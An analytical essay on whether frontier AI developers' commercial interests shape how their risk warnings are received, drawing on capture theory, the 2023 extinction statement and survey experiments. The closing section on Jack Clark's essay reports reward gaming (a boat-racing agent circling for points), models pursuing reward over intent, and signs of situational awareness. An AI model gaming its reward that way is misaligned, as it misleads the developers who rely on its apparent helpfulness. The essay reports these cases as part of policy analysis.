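# Do AI Developers' Commercial Interests Change How Their Risk Warnings Are Received?

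## What is in dispute, and how much a warning from an interested party can prove

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Executives at several of them have warned in testimony, essays and speeches that advanced AI could help people make weapons, escape human control or, at worst, threaten human survival. These companies also sell AI products and raise very large sums from investors to train stronger models. Critics have argued since at least 2023 that the warnings serve those commercial interests. The companies reply that the danger is real, and many researchers with no stake in them agree.

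In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, warned of AI's dangers while raising money from investors. On 26 October it registered to sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), six weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The registration document said that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section fills 93 pages, more than a quarter of the document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put its length at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the equivalent filing by Meta, the owner of Facebook. The sale still raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history, and on 19 November, the first day of trading, the share price briefly valued Anthropic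 at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei used the occasion to list misuse, economic disruption and loss of control again as dangers of AI, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

The dispute mixes up three questions that need different evidence: why a company issued a warning, whether the warning is true, and whether its framing or source changed what people believed, discussed or legislated. A person can believe the warnings and still distrust the companies giving them, as Daniel Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an advocacy group, fears that AI could cause nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Yet he told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026),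 that the companies' talk of danger serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

### Framing and source credibility

*Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), gave the definition that many later researchers start from. To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A company's warning about loss of control can do all four, by presenting the problem as a future system that nobody can stop, the cause as a race between developers, the careful developer as deserving credit, and the remedy as testing and coordination. President Trump frames the matter differently when he dismisses talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China. In his framing, the problem is a foreign rival and caution is a way of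 losing to it.

Entman illustrated the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of participants, but by only 22 percent when the researchers described it as one in which 400 people would die. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

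Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience judges a speaker to be. An audience can judge a speaker expert but not trustworthy, and this often happens with frontier developers. Their staff work with models that outsiders have not yet seen, which is a reason to think them expert, but they also profit from those models, which is a reason to doubt their candour. Disclosure means telling the audience about an employer, funder or financial stake that could bias the speaker. It gives the audience a reason to adjust its trust, but experiments are needed to show how people do adjust it. A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker's own interests, and audiences may therefore trust it more. An engineer who resigns over safety and gives up valuable shares makes such a statement, but an executive whose company grows more valuable as its products sound more powerful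 may not.

### Regulatory capture, and allies with different motives

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation, or a regulator, comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Economists trace the idea to George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued there that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. He thought a rule that keeps new firms out was better for existing firms than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk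 airlines since its creation in 1938.

Later economists kept Stigler's insight but softened his general claim. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of his article. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary by the Conversable Economist, reports Sam Peltzman's observation that a rule can do some good for health or safety and still favour large firms. American drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and big companies can bear the expense more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of business. A demanding safety test for AI models could plausibly have both effects. If so, evidence that a rule would help Anthropic or OpenAI against smaller rivals would not settle whether it also made anyone safer.

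In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked on regulation inside the US government, recalled his surprise that industry representatives did not always oppose costly regulations and occasionally feared he would succeed in removing them. He compared the situation to laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought this pairing works best when the public widely shares a concern, because a well-drafted rule can then limit competition while citizens see only its public purpose. He later described his theory as crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though by then other scholars had applied it to subjects from antitrust to trade agreements.

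We should apply the comparison to AI with care. Yandle explained who supports a law, and his account holds whether or not Sunday drinking does harm, so the bootleggers' profits are no evidence that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. In AI, the same person can also play both roles. An executive may sincerely fear the technology and also prefer the kind of rule that suits the company, without noticing how much of that preference comes from conviction and how much from convenience.

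### Three accusations and what each would lead one to expect

The capture charge is the accusation that a company warns of danger to obtain rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of this, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued along similar lines. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI firms generally of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller competitors. If the charge is right, we should expect a company to favour rules that most burden small or late entrants, resist rules that bind mainly itself, and lose interest when legislators exempt small firms.

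Some evidence from September 2026 loosely fits this. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight by that agency, which already tests some models. He said they preferred to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. Stosz has a stake as well, because he now works for one of the evaluation organisations that could gain or lose from the arrangement. His observation also supports a slightly different suspicion, that the companies want weak supervision for everyone, which they could want without wanting to exclude anybody. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years.

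The marketing charge is that a company warns of danger to make its product look powerful to customers and investors. The linguist Emily Bender said in The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". In June 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed preliminary paperwork for share sales, the academic Gary Marcus called their talk of a possible slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". If the charge is true, warnings should cluster around product launches and fundraising, focus on what the model can do, and stop short of scaring buyers away.

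A warning's timing alone is poor evidence of a commercial motive. The Daily Sabah noted that each company was releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, so almost any warning falls close to a launch. The risk section of Anthropic's share filing is also weak evidence. Companies that sell shares must disclose the risks, as Mint pointed out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, so some warning would have appeared whatever the company's marketing plans. That duty alone does not explain why Anthropic used 93 pages for its risks when SpaceX, which also builds AI models, used 38. But the extra length could reflect legal caution, a desire for publicity, or both.

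The distraction charge is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk had again displaced dangers that exist today, citing military AI systems already used to kill people as an example. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Unlike the other charges, the distraction charge can be true even if every speaker is sincere. It holds only if attention to present harms falls, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would, when talk of catastrophe rises. A company might also intend such a diversion and fail to achieve it.

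The accusations are hard to combine. To profit from both regulatory capture and marketing, a company must alarm legislators enough that they act while leaving customers and investors calm enough to buy. If it alarmed legislators too much, they could pass a law that ruined its marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to all three charges that such schemes, if real, "would be incredibly dumb". This dismisses the milder versions too quickly, because a company that expected only light regulation could hope to gain in both ways.

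### What a warning adds to a reader's estimate

A speaker's motive for making a statement weakens it as evidence, because the speaker might have made it even if it were false. The motive does not show that the statement is false. A seller of smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Probability theory gives a way to express how much a motive weakens the evidence.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI poses a serious danger. Suppose also that a company would be 90 percent likely to warn if the danger were real and 30 percent likely if it were not. In 100 such cases, the danger would be real in 20, and the company would warn in 18 of those. It would also warn in 24 of the 80 cases without serious danger. The company would therefore warn in 42 cases, and the danger would be real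 in 18 of them, so a warning would raise the reader's estimate from 20 percent to about 43 percent.

If the company benefits from sounding alarmed and would warn with probability 0.8 even without danger, false alarms occur in 64 of the 80 safe situations, and the estimate rises only to 18 in 82, or about 22 percent. If warning instead harms the company so much that it would issue a false warning with probability 0.05, there are only 4 false alarms, and the estimate rises to 18 in 22, or about 82 percent.

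| The company's situation | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Reader's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reason to warn falsely | 0.9 | 0.3 | about 43% |
| Strong reason to warn falsely | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 22% |
| False warnings are costly | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 82% |

How much a warning should change a reader's estimate of the danger depends on the ratio between the company's probability of warning when the danger is real and its probability of warning when it is not. If both are 0.9, a reader who started at 20 percent should stay there, so distrusting the warning completely is no reason to go lower. The reader should go below 20 percent only with grounds to think that the company warns more readily when there is no danger. A company might do this if it talked freely about remote risks and hid the ones its engineers had found.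 If it would warn with probability 0.3 under real danger and 0.6 otherwise, the estimate would drop to about 11 percent. But that is a stronger accusation than self-interest, and it needs its own evidence.

Repeated warnings from different companies are weaker evidence than they seem, because the companies may not have decided independently. If two companies each followed the pattern in the table's first row and did decide independently, their two warnings would raise the estimate to about 69 percent. The second warning would add little if that company copied the first or if both wanted the same law. Alexander's argument therefore relies heavily on people outside the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. He also shows that Amodei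 was debating how to prevent such an outcome in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

Alexander concludes that the stories of corporate plots are "clearly false", but his evidence supports a narrower claim. The survey gives a reason to take the danger seriously whatever the companies say, although the respondents were judging an event none of them has observed. Amodei's early record makes it hard to believe that he invented his fears to sell shares. A company with sincere fears could still time its warnings to its advantage or favour the remedies that suit it. Yandle's Baptists were also sincere, and the alcohol restrictions they supported still benefited bootleggers.

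Commercial interest is a reason to discount reassurances as well as warnings. LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Jensen Huang, who has complained of excessive alarm about AI, heads Nvidia, whose chips the developers buy. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares has similar reason to discount LeCun's and Huang's reassurances. In every case, the difficulty is that nobody can directly observe the false-alarm probability, and disagreements about the companies are often disagreements about that number.

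### What it would mean to shape the debate

Whether a warning is good evidence is a separate question from whether it influenced anyone. "Shaping public debate" can refer to at least three outcomes, one of which is what individuals believe. The best evidence on beliefs comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to read the same warning with different framing or from different speakers, then compare their answers. Polls show what people think at a given time but seldom why, and question wording can affect the answers. Entman cites research on attitudes to AIDS in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

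Another outcome is what journalists and politicians discuss. Researchers can count articles, speeches and hearings over time, but they must allow for the effect of events. When AI agents broke into outside websites in the summer of 2026, reporters would have written about it whatever any chief executive had said. Researchers also need to examine which remedies are discussed. Entman observed that American news coverage before the 1991 war with Iraq presented only two, war soon or sanctions with war probably later, and hardly mentioned negotiation. For AI, researchers would need to check whether remedies such as government inspection drop out of coverage, as well as how often the word "extinction" appears.

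The hardest outcome to trace is what legislators enact, because a law that resembles a company's proposal may owe nothing to the company. Useful evidence includes successive drafts, lobbying records and the thresholds that decide which developers a rule covers, along with some idea of what would have passed otherwise. Stigler's article offers a model in its study of truck weight limits, which every American state imposed in the early 1930s. He compared the limits across the 48 states and found that those on four-wheel trucks were looser where the roads were better, as would be expected if states wanted to protect their highways. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucking. The limits reflected both public purpose and private interest. The private interest was obvious in Texas and Louisiana,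 where a truck that served a single railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000.

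## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it distracts from present harms

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories wanted the whole world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside other dangers to entire societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. They gave no probability, no account of how extinction might happen and no proposal for a law. The organisers wrote in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted experts who took those risks seriously to know how many others did too. A text this short could attract people who agreed on little else, including people with very different interests in AI.

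### Who signed, and what readers could see of their interests

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in computer science. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. It notes that no leaders of Meta had signed.

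The statement's web page lists each signatory's job title and employer under a label, either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Of the first 49 people on the list in January 2026, 20 had a stated employer that builds AI models, so readers could see that many signatories worked for the companies they were warning about. But the labels do not separate those people from the rest. Hassabis and Amodei are listed as AI Scientists, like Hinton and Bengio, while Altman is listed as an Other Notable Figure, like the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

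A job title also discloses little, because it leaves out shares, consulting fees and former employers. Hinton is listed as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had said that same month that he was leaving Google, mainly so he could criticise the company freely. The list omits this history, which could make a reader trust him more or less.

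Journalists chose which signatories to put first. The Center headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", while the German broadcaster DW titled its report *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. On the day of the statement's release, the Los Angeles Times (2023) named Hassabis and Altman as notable signatories and asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Both descriptions were accurate, but someone who read only about executives had more reason to suspect a commercial motive than someone who read about scientists.

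### Licences in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

Two weeks before the statement, on 16 May, Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), quotes him suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, but his opening statement did not define that threshold. GeekWire reported that he said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. According to the law firm Pillsbury, at least four senators, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

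The proposal is compatible with opposite accounts of Altman's motives. A rule aimed at the largest developers would bind OpenAI before almost anyone else, which the capture charge would not lead us to expect. But a licence is also the kind of control over entry that Stigler described. OpenAI already had the staff and money to satisfy a licensing agency, while a start-up approaching the threshold for the first time might not. The industry was also divided on the idea. IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

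Gary Marcus, who testified beside them, directly questioned the companies' motives. He told the senators that the large companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should when the sums of money were so large. He recalled that OpenAI had once promised to work unconstrained by any need for financial return and had since become "largely beholden to Microsoft". Marcus did not conclude that the danger was invented, and he wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before release, much as drugs go through clinical trials. He was glad that Altman had mentioned outside testing.

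A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents about the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September 2022, the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself. OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, and to exempt some uses in schools and hiring.

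The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment and placed fewer duties on the makers of large general models. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". OpenAI's paper may not have been the cause, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of policymakers, that the draft had changed a good deal since, and that it supported the law's aim.

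OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman's testimony, so the company could have changed its mind by then. But in May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a remark he soon withdrew. OpenAI's requests in Brussels would also have reduced the obligations of every company selling general-purpose models, so they are better evidence that it wanted weak supervision than that it wanted to shut out rivals. Together with the testimony, they show OpenAI resisting duties on products it already sold while proposing licences for more powerful ones, which is the pattern described by critics who make the distraction charge.

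By May 2025 Altman was asking Congress only for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier plan for a licensing agency. Whether he had proposed licences purely to protect OpenAI or purely out of fear, he might have been expected to keep pressing for them as competition grew and the models became more powerful. He may have adapted to a Congress that had become more interested in beating China.

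### The first accusations and the replies

Before the statement, researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing current issues. They were talking mainly about films and popular books. In June 2023 critics turned the same worry into an accusation against companies and their allies.

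At the RightsCon conference that month, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argued that the extinction narrative was a diversion, spread by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. She questioned the credibility of anyone who moved from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch called for attention to known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. The editors of *Nature* compared the talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand", in a passage that Price (2023) quotes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* in order to attack it. They claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

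These accusations fit some signatories much better than others. Gebru's point about investors applies to Altman and Amodei, but not obviously to Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, or Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament official, who both signed. The *Nature* editors also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion, which is hard to reconcile with a list that includes Robock and Kane. A critic could still answer that such people are Baptists in Yandle's sense, whose names make the companies' message more respectable.

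People with stakes in AI also made the distraction charge. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta was building its own large models, and its leaders had not signed the statement, so there is as much reason to be wary of Clegg's scepticism as of Altman's warning.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared the views of such prominent people with the public's. They used interviews with the 100 people TIME named the most influential in AI in 2023, about a third of them from industry, and sorted the remarks into hopes and fears. They then asked 330 Americans for theirs. The public mostly feared AI getting out of control, while the influential group emphasised regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention from their alleged focus on monetizing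 AI's potential". The interviews can't support that claim about motive, because sorting remarks by subject doesn't show why people made them.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had answered the distraction charge in the press release. He named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and said that governments and the industry "need to also seriously confront" the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, replied to *Nature* that the worse a potential disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He used the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights.

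If Price is right, it matters less how far readers discount the companies. In the invented example earlier, a reader who thought the company had strong reason to warn falsely still ended at about 22 percent, far above one in 10 million. Price considered the objection that his rule would let any sufficiently lurid claim stop any activity, and answered that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. He is not neutral himself, having once been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His rule also establishes only that a risk deserves attention, not how much money or expert time it should receive when other harms need them too, which is what the distraction charge is about.

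### Testing the charge on 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the charge. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, took the hypothesis from critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who argued in 2023 that the extinction narrative diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. They recruited participants through the online panel Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They ran Study 1 on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part more than once.

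In each study, Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, which covered AI's threat to human existence, its immediate dangers, or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they judged how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions.

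The table gives the average difference between people who read the existential headlines and people who read none. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. With that many tests, a few p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance, so the researchers also reported adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard.

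| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
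| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Instead, they were higher in six of the seven comparisons, although only the difference in Study 1 is statistically clear. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and as more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read.

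The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 in participants' ratings of how serious immediate harms would be. It narrowly misses statistical significance after adjustment, and it is larger than most of the other effects. Study 3 used the same question with more people and found a small rise, so chance is a plausible explanation for the earlier fall. But Study 3 included no Britons, so the fall could still have come from the British half of Study 2.

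Study 3 found no effect, and its published p-values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point likelihood and impact scales is unlikely. Any distraction is therefore probably small for people who have just read five headlines. The experiment did not measure the effect of months of such coverage, or of an editor with room for only one AI story choosing the one about extinction. It also varied what the headlines were about, but did not compare a warning from a company head with the same warning from a professor. Hoes summarized the findings cautiously in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

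### The argument taken apart

In a philosophical analysis of the charge, Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of it from newspapers, blogs and interviews and reconstructed them as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they advocate self-regulation, it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their legislative proposals. The second premise is that these effects would distract from the harms AI causes today. To test these premises, they asked of each supposed effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

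Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT both excited investors and alarmed researchers. More investment also does not necessarily reduce attention to present harms, since companies could spend some of the money on fixing them.

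Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that academics, politicians and others without executives' self-interest had also signed the 2023 statement. Executives have long dominated policy discussion in other industries, and in tobacco and energy they typically played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but they blamed ordinary corporate behaviour for this and thought that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulation. That last inference is too quick, because such talk may strengthen the case for rules on future models without helping a person whom an AI system has wrongly refused a loan.

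They found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future, though they accepted that companies could distract people by speaking only of abstract future systems while playing down present harms. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which does not suggest a company eager to spread alarm. But in both cases the companies were reacting to trouble of their own, and neither case shows what executives choose to talk about when they testify or publish essays.

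Their examples of politicians' actions came from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it neglected the dangers of smaller ones. These are good counterexamples to the claim that legislators care only about the future, but they are too few to show what legislators generally care about. States have also passed more AI laws since then.

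Swoboda and colleagues rejected the second premise because giving more attention and resources to one cause does not always leave less for another. They acknowledged, however, that causes can compete when they share a budget. An organisation worried about today's models might pay to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that work ineffective. Swoboda and colleagues therefore allowed for some distraction but judged the charge "largely unsupported".

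They show that critics have not proved distraction, but it may still have occurred. They observed that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady and that funders still supported AI ethics organisations. But interest and funding might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. One co-author, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Readers who discount OpenAI's arguments should also discount these, though they can check these arguments for themselves.

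### Money, expertise and legislators' time

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, cautioned against reading too much into the survey experiments. They accepted that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but regarded the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open. Their objection was that a foundation can move its grants, a doctoral student can pick a different topic and a committee can call different witnesses without any change in public opinion.

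Some critics treat it as established that extinction warnings distract from present harms. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, listed the diversion of policy attention and funding among the "direct, observable consequences" of extinction talk. His example of misallocation was annual AI research and development spending, which he put at $52 billion in 2020 and projected at $250 billion for 2025. Those figures cover spending on building AI in general. To support his claim, he would need figures showing that money or staff moved from work on bias, surveillance or jobs to work on extinction, and would not have moved otherwise.

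The May 2023 hearing offers a little evidence that warnings about extinction did not distract legislators from present harms. In his opening remarks the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud and deepfakes. He later quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked about those. Altman answered about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that Altman had not yet named his worst fear.

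European legislators also kept present harms in view. Two weeks after the statement, the European Parliament approved duties for large general models that included preventing illegal content and disclosing the use of copyrighted training data. Most of that text was in preparation before the statement appeared, so it is weak evidence about the statement's influence. In Britain, the House of Lords described apocalyptic concerns as exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but their warning shows that the distraction charge had reached legislators and that at least some of them were wary of being distracted.

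The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is harder to dismiss as evidence of distraction. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledged that it emphasised existential risk, and compared it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison works only if present AI harms have international forums of their own. If they do not, a summit devoted mainly to future dangers takes up time that ministers could have spent on present harms and will not make up elsewhere. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to track the same governments' meetings, budgets and appointments over several years and compare them with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

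The two sets of concerns may also overlap more than either side suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harms from existing systems could magnify other threats to humanity's survival. If so, work on those harms would reduce both kinds of risk, and the choice between them would be partly false. The paper proposed mechanisms but did not estimate the size of the effect, so it does not help an official with one post to fill choose between a specialist in discrimination and a specialist in loss of control.

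Some evidence suggests that extinction warnings have less effect than either their critics or the people who issue them suppose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and reported that concern rose when a message dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health, while campaigns centred on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations that want the public to act, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a person can become slightly more worried about catastrophe and still do nothing. If the result holds up, a company could warn of extinction with little fear of starting a public movement against itself. Its warnings could also dissipate political will, whatever its intention, a suspicion Kokotajlo voiced about the companies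 when the distraction charge returned in September 2026.

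## Jack Clark's essay, the charge of regulatory capture, and the laws at issue

The charge of regulatory capture is about laws, and a law's wording shows which companies it binds. In October 2025 the White House and Anthropic quarreled publicly over the charge. The dispute began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, which he first gave as a speech at a conference in Berkeley.

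### What Clark feared and what he asked for

Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light. The child finds only a lampshade or a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said humanity finds "true creatures", meaning the AI systems of 2025 and those to come. He thought many people badly wanted to believe these systems were only a pile of clothes, and that some were spending a great deal of money to encourage that belief.

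Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go. Over a decade at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he had watched AI models gain new abilities as developers trained them with more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. But he said developers "grow" these systems instead of designing them part by part, and don't fully understand the result. His example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. It showed more signs of situational awareness than earlier models, sometimes behaving as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark added that his argument did not depend on whether such a system is conscious, only on people's inability to fully explain or predict its behaviour.

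Clark's fear was mostly about AI systems' goals. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat never finished the race because it kept circling back to the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire on the way. Clark saw the same problem in language models that developers reward for seeming helpful, since a model may learn to pursue the reward instead of what the developers intended. He also noted that AI tools were already writing some of the code for their successors. He could not rule out that a later system would want a say in its own design, though he did not call the existing tools self-improving AI.

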